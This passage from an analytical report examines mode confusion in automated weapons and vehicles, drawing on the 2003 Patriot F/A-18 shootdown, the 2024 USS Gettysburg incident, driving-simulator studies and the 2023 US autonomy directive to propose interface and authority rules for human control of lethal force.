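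The same choice arises when the machine starts the change of control. Inagaki reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At level five, the machine acts only if the human approves. At level six, it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. An overloaded operator who misses the machine's message gets no help at level five, but at level six gets help and may not know it. Level six is therefore better suited to actions that are urgent and easy to reverse, and level five to actions that would do serious harm if the machine were wrong.

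### Sharing control instead of trading it

In traded control, the human and the machine take turns performing a task. In shared control, both work on it at the same time, so there is no handover for the operator to miss. De Winter traces this distinction to a 1978 work by Sheridan and William Verplank. Inagaki describes three forms of sharing. The machine can extend what the human can do, as power steering does, or reduce the human's effort, as when a car gently steers towards the centre of its lane. The two can also divide the task, with the driver steering while the car controls its speed.

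*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and traded steering in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual reality headset and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. The car travelled at a constant 50 kilometres per hour. Each participant drove once with manual steering, then four times with each type of automation, in random order. Once during every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

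With shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. With traded control, the driver started the shift to manual steering by applying more than a slight force, which made the automation let go immediately. The automation started the shift back once the driver's force had stayed below that threshold for a second. It took back the steering gradually, with no sound or message.

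George and colleagues expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results varied overall.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time when the car steered towards the motorcyclist | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer | 0.35 |
| Greatest force the driver applied | Lower | 0.57 |
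| Number of times the driver intervened | Higher | 1.37 |
| Conflict between the driver's and the car's steering | No clear difference | 0.10 |

The difference in reaction time is large, but George and colleagues measured reaction time differently for the two systems. They measured it until the driver's force began to oppose the automation's under shared control, and until authority passed to the driver under traded control. They also defined interventions differently. Time to collision is a fairer comparison because it depends only on how the vehicles moved, and it shows a smaller advantage for shared control.

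Participants rated how well they understood the car and how much control they felt they had, but the study did not test whether they knew who was steering at a given moment. They felt more in control with shared steering, and several found it hard to readjust after abrupt takeovers. But drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure also tended to report more control, so ratings of control are not a good substitute for a test of mode awareness.

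The result probably also overstates the advantage of sharing over a well-designed traded system. George and colleagues deliberately left out the warnings and takeover requests that such a system might use, and described their findings as preliminary. The drivers knew the automation might fail, and drove for less than two minutes at a time. They might not keep correcting a shared system on a long, uneventful journey.

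Sharing also suits some tasks better than others. Two steering forces can be combined into a compromise, but two conflicting judgments about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile can't. In the Dutch naval system, the officer and the machine both assess every track, but if they disagree, the ship can act on only one conclusion. Even when forces can be combined, the human needs to know that the machine is still applying one. Before the A300 crash at Nagoya, the crew and the autopilot had been making opposing control inputs.

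## What happened when an air defence crew misjudged its engagement mode?

On 2 April 2003, during the American-led invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an officer had ordered the launchers to get ready without realising that they would then fire by themselves. As on the McCain, someone began a transfer of control without knowing its extent.

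Some of the most important details of the case come only from John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. He had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and, after the invasion, led the Army's efforts to improve its operators' vigilance.

### How Patriot came to fight in automatic mode

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station with a crew, and launchers. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. A battery can fire without an operator's approval in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

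Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are more kinds of objects to confuse. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too fast and complex for a human to direct each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home confident in automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automating air defence and urged Army developers to be cautious, but did not persuade them.

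### The order to make the launchers ready

In late March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Hawley writes that commanders then had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

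On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes this false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system engaged the track.

Two PAC-3 interceptors, then a new type, hit White's aircraft. A PAC-3 destroys its target by colliding with it, and turns on its seeker as it approaches. In Hawley's account, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

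Hawley gives two possible explanations for the order, both of which are failures of mode awareness. The director may not have known that the batteries were in automatic mode. This would be a mode error, since the order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. Or the director may have known the mode but forgotten, under pressure, that making a launcher ready would cause it to fire. This would be a failure to predict what the machine would do in that mode.

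### One order with two meanings

The engagement mode and the launcher status give four possible states. Working through them by hand is a small version of the search Rushby's program did for the MD-88 autopilot.

| Engagement mode | Launchers | If the system detects a threat | Effect of "Bring your launchers to ready" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | Nothing fires | **Prepare:** an operator must still authorise the shot |
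| Semi-automatic | Ready | Nothing fires until an operator authorises it | None |
| Automatic | Standby | Nothing fires | **Fire:** the system shoots unless an operator stops it |
| Automatic | Ready | The system shoots unless an operator stops it | None |

Nothing fires in either mode while the launchers are on standby, so the director could not have inferred the mode from what the launchers were doing. Similarly, the Flight 214 crew could not tell HOLD from IDLE when the thrust levers were fully back. The command post's displays may have shown the mode, but Hawley does not describe them.

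The safeguard created this ambiguity. Before the Tornado incident, a battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready would fire without an order. With the launchers on standby, the battery waited for a human, much as it would in semi-automatic mode. But in semi-automatic mode the operator decides whether to shoot after the launchers are ready. Under the new arrangement the operator had to decide before readying the launchers, and the order to ready them, which carried out the decision to shoot, sounded like an order to prepare.

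The arrangement gave people a chance to intervene. If the launchers had been ready, the system could have fired at the false track without an order from the director. A director who fully understood the arrangement could have used the delay to check the track.

Switching the batteries to semi-automatic would have removed the ambiguity, but they might then have responded too slowly to real missiles. It is hard to say how much time a crew had. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives rough times for detecting a launch, verifying the threat and preparing an interceptor that total 50 to 100 seconds. It puts the flight time of one Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud, at three to four minutes. If these figures are right, a crew would sometimes have had time for a human decision, but not a long one, because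 the interceptor also needs time to reach its target.

### Where the official account differs

US Central Command, which ran the war, published only a summary of its investigation, in December 2004. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The second battery's report seemed to confirm the first, which made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If it literally ordered the launch, the director meant to fire and there was no mode error.

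The summary's wording is less clear. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an online rewrite of an NBC report, quotes the summary as saying that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two interceptors were launched. It adds that the staff violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. This fits Hawley's account better, because it describes an ordered change of status followed by a launch. But the summary also says that the staff had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests that they expected to fire very soon.

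| | Hawley | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby after the Tornado incident | Yes | Not mentioned, but the order to "launch status" implies that the battery was not yet able to fire |
| Batteries in automatic mode | Yes | Bertuccelli says the shootdowns were "believed to be" in automatic |
| Director's intention | To prepare | To launch, according to The Washington Post |
| What the operators saw | A false track caused by interference | The jet, which they mistook for a missile |
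| Consequences for the director | An Army board recommended a reprimand | Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted |

Hawley is therefore the only source for the standby practice, the exact words of the order and the director's misunderstanding. He had unusually good access, having discussed the findings with the officer who led the Army's inquiry. But he published this account almost 14 years after the event, and it supports an argument he had been making since 1992. His version is the more likely one because it explains why an order about launch status led directly to a launch, but no published record confirms what the director was thinking.

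### What the mode does not explain

The mode explains why the missiles launched when they did, but not why the system reported a missile. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol suggests that batteries placed close together picked up each other's radar signals. This could have produced false targets, which the system then matched with real aircraft nearby. His hypothesis would partly reconcile Hawley's account of a false track with Central Command's account of a misidentified jet. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, a think tank, adds that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

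The mode also does not explain why the interceptors hit the F/A-18. Hawley thinks the jet was simply in the wrong place. Postol thinks the interceptors' homing had a separate fault, because they should have searched only a limited area but made large course corrections to reach aircraft whose paths were very different from those of the supposed targets.

The operators also had little help in recognising friendly aircraft. An electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a coded signal to an aircraft, and a friendly one replies automatically. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, who said that tests had exposed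 communications problems in identifying friend or foe as far back as the early 1990s. But if Hawley is right that the track was false, there was no aircraft at that position to reply, so even a perfect IFF system might not have exposed the error.

A good shared picture of the airspace could have shown that a friendly jet was nearby. The board found that the different services' radars and command systems did not reliably exchange or match their tracks. It wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone", and in some cases even its link to its own battalion was weak.

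The board also explains why rare errors mattered. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot batteries. If every aircraft had passed every battery once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three incidents. Most aircraft did not pass every battery, so the real number was lower, but the board thought it could still have been in the millions. The same batteries faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending. Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, instead calculates the rate per engagement and finds that two of Patriot's eleven engagements (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft.

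The third shortfall the board identified was Patriot's way of operating. Its protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but not conditions in which friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Hawley adds that the Army had reduced training and crew experience after 1991, and that it rewarded crews in training for completing set drills rather than questioning the system. Commanders reinforced the belief that Patriot's engagement decisions were reliable.

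These problems make it uncertain whether White would have survived if the director had understood the mode. The director might have checked the track before making the launchers ready, and found the mistake. The mode error, if there was one, removed that last chance to reconsider. But two batteries had apparently confirmed the threat, and the operators had learned to trust the system, so they might well have fired deliberately a few seconds later.

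### The reprimand

According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement, not for giving the order. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and the board thought there had been enough evidence to do so.

Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The crew had followed its Army training, and he doubts that it knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18. The timing supports his objection. White's father said Navy officials had told him that White saw the launches and tried to evade the missiles, which destroyed his plane in less than ten seconds. In that time, a director who thought the launchers were only getting ready would have had to notice the launch, work out why it had happened, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and order an abort. On Flight 214, the instructor needed about 17 seconds just to notice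 a low airspeed. The board may have had evidence that Hawley does not mention, but a reprimand for the missed abort would have punished the director for not recovering from a situation that the standby arrangement had created.

Hawley says only that the board recommended the reprimand, which could be consistent with Central Command's statement that no disciplinary action was warranted. Central Command's chief ordered a review of the findings before their release, and officials may have dropped the recommendation by then.

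### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, commanders barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use a more reliable, unencrypted form of IFF, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. The ban removed the two automatic states from the four, so an order to make the launchers ready could only mean "prepare".

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, went further and required the batteries to get its specific approval for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time to ask, and writes that it effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the rule was not tested against them. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

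The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control over major actions, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to its engagement decisions and taught crews how to question a classification. But it had not lengthened training substantially, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

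### Was the Gettysburg shootdown a mode case?

A shootdown can reasonably be called a mode case if it meets three conditions:

1. The weapon had modes in which the same action, or the same failure to act, had different effects.
2. Someone responsible for it was wrong about which mode was active or what it would do.
3. That mistake affected whether the weapon fired.

Patriot clearly meets the first condition. The F/A-18 case meets the other two only if Hawley's account is right. The public evidence does not support calling the Tornado incident a mode case, because the system misclassified the aircraft and the rules allowed the crew to engage what they thought was an attacking missile.

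Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser had been defending the carrier group against drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and its crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

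The US Navy published a redacted investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the ship's system labelled the two jets "unknown" rather than "friendly". The investigators blamed distractions among the sailors on duty and an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Link 16 is a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on duty did not know IFF had failed, because the faults had not been properly reported.

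This false belief resembles mode confusion because the sailors were wrong about the state of their equipment, and the mistake made them more likely to fire. An aircraft's failure to reply is some evidence that it is hostile only when IFF is working, but the label on the screen may look the same when IFF has failed.

But a broken IFF system is a fault, not a mode, since it is no longer working as designed. The captain also meant to shoot. The investigators called that decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" and said that the captain had low situational awareness. A clearer display of the engagement mode would not have changed the captain's mind, because the captain was mistaken about the target, not about what the weapon would do.

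The crew had deliberately reduced the ship's radar coverage while its helicopter landed, which changed what they could see, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. This could also suggest a mode problem, but there is no indication in the published accounts that anyone misjudged the setting.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (sailors did not challenge mistakes firmly enough), and poor cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Afterwards the Navy started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million on fixing faults in Aegis, the combat system that the Gettysburg and many other warships use. None of the published findings mentions an engagement-mode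 error, so the shootdown should not count as a case of mode error.

The redactions cover many of the investigation's conclusions, according to Air Force Times. They could conceal a problem with the ship's engagement mode, but nothing in the public version suggests one.

### How little is public

Of these three shootdowns, only the 2003 F/A-18 case can be called a probable case of a misjudged mode, and that judgement depends on one author. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and even the board's members often had too little data to determine exact causes. Central Command took 20 months to release a summary that did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a missile.

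Even less information is available at first about newer cases. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That statement does not show whether anyone misjudged a mode. Too few cases are described in detail to calculate from public records how often mode confusion contributes to friendly fire. Aviation researchers can compare hundreds of incident reports with simulator experiments, but a weapon's modes and displays are often secret, and so is what its crew believed when they fired.

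## What does the evidence imply for weapons whose engagement mode can change during an engagement?

Few shootdowns are publicly documented in detail, so designers of engagement modes have to take most of their evidence from cockpits. The causes of mode confusion probably apply to weapons too, but the percentages don't, because they come from airline pilots, flight instructors and students doing different work. The same mistake is also more dangerous in a weapon than in an airliner.

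### From the cockpit to the weapon

Engagement modes share the features that make autopilot modes hard to follow. A weapon can change mode by itself when some condition is met. It can also be armed, like the Patriot batteries in 2003, which were in automatic mode and needed only an order to ready their launchers before they could fire. The crew has to watch many tracks, talk on the radio and follow orders from elsewhere, so nobody can watch the mode constantly. The changes that matter most are also rare. A crew that has never seen its weapon switch to automatic during an attack has had no chance to correct its mental model of that change, just as a pilot who has never aborted a takeoff at 40 knots has had no chance to learn how the autopilot modes behave then.

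Pilots usually have time to recover, however. Fewer than one in ten of the surprises in the Dutch survey put the aircraft into an undesired state. Many mode mistakes with a weapon would also be harmless, because nothing would be in range to shoot at. But once the weapon has a target, the crew can't count on having time to recover. After a launch, they may have a few seconds to abort the interceptor, or no way to stop it at all.

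Pilots also tend to discover a wrong mode from how the aircraft moves. Johnson and Pritchett's experiment showed that this safeguard is imperfect, but a weapon crew may not have even that. A launcher on standby looks the same in both engagement modes, so the crew's first sign of a wrong mode may be a missile launch.

Two pilots sit side by side, so each has some chance of seeing what the other selects. An air defence crew may be spread over a control station, a distant command post and several launchers. The officer who gave the order in 2003 was at the battalion's command post, away from the battery that fired. In such a system, people at one site can change the mode, or see it change, without anyone at another site knowing.

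Finally, the frequency of an unusual combination of events in past flights is a fair guide to future ones because no one is trying to put an airliner's autothrottle into HOLD. Past frequency is a less reliable guide for weapons. An enemy who learns that a weapon changes mode when it loses its radio link, or when it detects several missiles at once, can jam the link or launch decoys. An attacker could also use the sequences of events printed by a program like Rushby's as instructions.

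### When a drone loses its pilot

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopter drones. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) reports that the operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. If a drone then lost the pilot's signal, it could adjust its own flight path, identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact.

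The loss of the link thus shifted control from the human to the machine. Just Security mentions the screens on which operators chose their targets but does not describe what those screens showed after the link failed. If the video came over the same link, it would have stopped at about the moment the software took over. A lost picture can also mean that the drone has crashed or been shot down. The operator would then have known that they had lost control, but not whether the drone was guiding itself or which aircraft it was heading for.

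It is less clear whether the drone's firing authority increased. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A row of parked bombers chosen by the operator would probably qualify as such a group. The software might choose which bomber to hit, but the operator would have made the more important choice of which group to attack.

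That choice can go out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks. If they do, their mode has the same name as before but permits something the person who approved the attack may not have had in mind.

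Some weapons can select targets as well as finish an attack. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that can wait over an area before it attacks. It can reportedly find, select and engage targets without an operator. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can also carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to engage. Design and procedure, not a lack of capability, keep a human in charge of firing such a drone. An operator would need to know if someone had changed the setting that requires a human decision.

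### How many seconds a signal needs

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a hearing in Washington where critics raised the concern in the headline. For a mode change, designers can estimate in advance whether humans will keep up. The operator has to notice the change, understand it, decide whether to stop it and act. A signal can prevent an unwanted launch only if

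*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time from the signal to the launch.*

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since there are no published reaction times for engagement-mode changes. The times to notice are loosely based on two results from aviation: the instructor on Flight 214 took about 17 seconds to detect the low airspeed, and Sklar and Sarter's pilots could respond to a vibration in about two seconds.

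| Step | Changed label on a screen (seconds) | Vibration and a plain message (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | 15 | 2 |
| Understand it | 10 | 4 |
| Decide whether to stop it | 5 | 5 |
| Act | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 13 |

Whether 13 seconds is fast enough depends on the weapon and the attack.

| Time from signal to launch | With the label | With the vibration and message | What can prevent an unwanted launch |
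|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 28 seconds to spare | 47 seconds to spare | Either signal |
| 20 seconds | 12 seconds too late | 7 seconds to spare | Only the better signal |
| 8 seconds | 24 seconds too late | 5 seconds too late | Only a restriction on the mode change |

If the crew can abort the missile in flight, its flight time extends the deadline. With eight seconds to launch and another nine to impact, a crew that needed 13 seconds would have four seconds to spare. On these figures, even the better signal would have come too late in the 2003 case, when the missiles took less than ten seconds to reach the aircraft.

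Designers can gain time by making the weapon wait before a new mode takes effect, but the delay also uses up time for defence. The longest delay that still allows an interception is

*warning time − the interceptor's flight time.*

If the radar detects a missile 60 seconds before impact and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, the weapon can wait up to 40 seconds before firing, which is ample time for a 13-second delay. With 30 seconds' warning, the weapon can wait only 10 seconds, and the crew can't finish the four steps in that time.

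These totals also don't show how many crews are slow or inattentive. Suppose 90 per cent of crews notice the signal, and 80 per cent of those finish the remaining steps before the launch. The signal then works in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of cases, and 28 per cent of unwanted mode changes can still end in a launch. A restriction that stops the weapon from changing mode doesn't depend on anyone noticing a signal.

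When a drone loses its link, its operator can't send it a command, even if they learn of the mode change immediately and have several minutes before impact. Any limit on what the drone does next therefore has to be in place before the link fails.

### Who may raise a weapon's firing authority?

One option is to forbid a weapon from increasing its own firing authority during an engagement. The weapon could still reduce that authority, and a human could still raise it. Several critics of American policy hold views that lend this option some support, though they were not writing specifically about mode changes. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the risks of autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary what safeguards would accompany any revision that limited operators' ability to exercise judgement over the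 use of force. That month Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026).

The best argument for a ban is that a weapon would normally switch itself to automatic because its sensors had detected a serious attack, and the sensors could be wrong. The switch would then remove the human check just when the crew needed it. The false missile track in 2003 would probably have triggered any switch of this kind.

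A ban on weapons switching themselves to automatic mode could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Missiles can arrive faster than a crew can respond, so under a ban the crew might select automatic mode in advance and leave it on for much longer. Suppose a battery is under attack for ten minutes of a twelve-hour watch. If it could switch itself, it would spend ten minutes in automatic mode. If the crew had to choose beforehand, the battery might spend all 720 minutes in that mode, with friendly aircraft passing the whole time. This comparison somewhat understates the self-switching weapon's time in automatic mode, because false tracks would also trigger the switch.

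The ban also leaves a problem when a weapon loses authority. If the weapon goes back to semi-automatic mode while the crew still believes it will fire by itself, a real missile can get through. Crews therefore need a signal whenever the weapon gains or loses authority.

A less strict rule would let the weapon raise its own level of automation if it announced the change, delayed it and let the crew reverse it. This resembles level six on Sheridan's scale, where the machine acts unless a human objects in time. It also resembles the preset limits that Arciszewski and colleagues proposed for automation on warships. The crew would get help when overloaded but could refuse it when attentive, and the weapon would spend less time in automatic mode.

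This rule works only if the delay ends before the first launch, because the crew can reverse a mode change but not a missile strike. The rule therefore works least well when time is short, which is when the case for automation is strongest. An enemy could also use decoys to trigger the announcement repeatedly. After many false alarms, the crew might let the change go ahead out of habit, or refuse a change they needed.

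Others would accept a commander authorising in advance the conditions in which the weapon may switch to automatic, without anyone having to approve or notice each change. Officials have come close to this position in statements about responsibility. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, discuss a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that likewise places accountability for military AI within the chain of command.

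A commander who decides hours beforehand can consult lawyers, check where friendly aircraft will be and take time to think. An operator with eight seconds can do none of this, so their right to object may be only nominal. A signed authorisation also shows who is answerable if the weapon hits the wrong target.

But an authorisation is reliable only if the commander understands its conditions. Even people who knew Joshi and colleagues' flight guidance system well had overlooked two of the ways into one mode, and a commander would probably know less about the weapon's software. The situation can also change after the commander signs, as it did for the imaginary tank formation. And someone can be responsible for a weapon without knowing which mode it is in, like the officer in the chain of command who gave the order in 2003.

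Advance authorisation therefore looks necessary but not sufficient. Cockpit evidence supports a default ban on weapons raising their own level of automation, with an exception for weapons that can wait longer than nearly all crews have needed in tests. If an attack is too fast to allow that wait, a human should select automatic mode beforehand, for a limited time, area and type of target. Those limits would also reduce the ban's main drawback, which is the exposure of friendly aircraft.

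### What the crew should see, hear and feel

The table lists eight requirements for the interface of a weapon with more than one engagement mode. The last column gives the closest match in the 2023 directive.

| Requirement | Finding behind it | Closest clause in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| State in plain words what the weapon will do if the operator does nothing | HOLD did not tell the crew of Flight 214 that nothing was controlling their speed | Clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform |
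| Show the mode and launcher status together, with the effect of the next order | The order in 2003 meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in the other | Transparent feedback on system status |
| Announce machine-started changes through a second sense, with a signal that has no other use | Pilots noticed nearly all changes by vibration; people stop responding to frequent alarms | None specific |
| Mark the change until someone acknowledges it | The green box on Flight 214 disappeared after ten seconds | None specific |
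| Show what would trigger the next change and how close it is | Vakil's pilots foresaw speed limits 40 to 60 seconds sooner with a side view of the path | None specific |
| Show the same state at every site, and who has control | Nobody in charge on the McCain knew that steering had moved to another station | None specific |
| Show when an input that the decision depends on has failed | The Gettysburg's crew did not know that its IFF system was not working | Transparent feedback on system status |
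| Provide one control that withholds fire in every mode | On the 737 MAX, pulling the column stopped the trim motor in some states but not in others | Clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions |

Controlled experiments support two of these requirements, the signal through a second sense and the display of upcoming changes, although the participants were pilots and mostly expected something to happen. The requirements on launcher status, shared displays and failed inputs each come from a single case, and in the launcher case the misunderstanding is only probable. No published experiment has tested the whole set of requirements on a weapon crew.

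Some of the requirements also conflict. A display that shows the mode, the launcher status, failed inputs and upcoming triggers may be too crowded to read during an attack. The plain statement of what happens if the operator does nothing should take priority, because it is the one thing the operator must know when there is no time to read the rest. The weapon should require acknowledgement only when firing authority changes, so that confirming does not become a habit.

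Two recent lists support several of these requirements. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, derived fourteen design rules from a review of 120 articles. They recommend that designers present signals through different senses so that one does not mask another, give each important signal a feature that no other signal shares, and show current data beside past data and expected future values. In complex and uncertain situations, they prefer information that is always on the display to information that appears only when something happens. That favours displaying the firing rule permanently and using the vibration to supplement it.

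Jalaeian and colleagues revised the list of rules after eight practitioners tried it on five designs, and again after thirteen more each applied it to two technologies. These trials are evidence that designers can understand and use the rules. The practitioners scored the designs and commented on the rules' wording, so the trials did not measure whether operators made fewer errors with designs that followed the rules.

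Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and research papers and sorted them into six categories. They took many of their categories from a NASA standard because it covers concrete matters, including the notification of mode changes. They then applied the scheme to 448 further requirements and could classify 412 (92 per cent).

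Mavridou and colleagues' categories are useful here because they separate information from control. The requirement that a robot report its status is in a different category from the requirement that a human set its level of automation. A weapon could signal every mode change clearly and still be able to give itself firing authority, so weapons designers need both kinds of requirement. The final category includes the principle that humans keep a means of overriding the machine, but an override is of little use to a crew that does not know the weapon is about to fire.

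### What the rules require

On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the 2023 directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, but no replacement seems to have appeared, so the 2023 text is still the one to examine. Congress has also been working on its own rules, some of which a Senate panel approved in the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

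The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Officials could read this wording broadly enough to cover most of the eight requirements, but a contractor could also argue that the word AUTO in a corner of the screen is transparent feedback. The interface clauses don't mention mode changes, armed states or crews at several sites.

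The directive's section on testing is more relevant to this problem. It defines an "operating state" and a "state transition matrix", which describes how a system can move from one state to another. When engineers change the software of a weapon already in service, testers have to identify any new operating states. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each one, and a change to the matrix may require retesting the whole system. An analyst could also use the matrix for much of a search like Rushby's, but would have to add a model of what the operator believes, which the directive does not require.

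Under another clause of the directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended must stop or get further input from the operator. Uncertainty should therefore reduce the weapon's authority, which fits with a ban on the weapon increasing it. The directive has no separate rule for a lost link, but a drone without a link can't ask for input, so under this clause it would have to stop. The clause only takes effect if the drone can detect that it has exceeded the intended limits, and software that mistakes a scattered group of tanks for the original formation will not detect any conflict.

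The directive also does not require a human to approve each attack, although the statement quoted by NOTUS claims that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under it. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and defines autonomous weapons as ones that can select and engage targets without further intervention. It exempts some of these weapons from review by senior officials, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or very large attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably qualify. The interface clauses would still apply to it, but senior officials would not have to check its interface before it entered service.

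The American military also has a general human engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472, which covers displays and controls on all kinds of equipment. The directive cites the military's system safety standard in its safety clauses but does not cite MIL-STD-1472 in its interface clauses. Whoever writes a weapon's requirements therefore has to decide how to apply MIL-STD-1472 to changes of firing authority.

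Airliner rules are more specific about modes. The certification condition for the A320 already required an indication of every armed mode. The American rule for flight guidance systems, as amended in 2006, also covers transitions between modes. If the same rule applied to Patriot, its designers would have to show the crew when the weapon was one condition away from firing.

Even these rules leave gaps. In *Evaluation Issues for a Flight Deck Interface*, Mumaw, Haworth and colleagues (2019) listed 40 questions that an evaluator should ask about a cockpit, including how modes behave and change, whether data is valid and whether the pilots share an understanding. They compared the questions with the American certification rules and found that some had no corresponding rule. A newer rule on how equipment supports the crew, 14 CFR 25.1302, had helped, but they found no consistent approach to applying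 it.

A rule also has an effect only if weapons programmes follow it. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes a congressional watchdog's finding that military AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. The interface clauses are separate from those guidelines but just as general. Compliance would be easier to check if each requirement came with a test that a design could fail.

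### Testing whether crews notice

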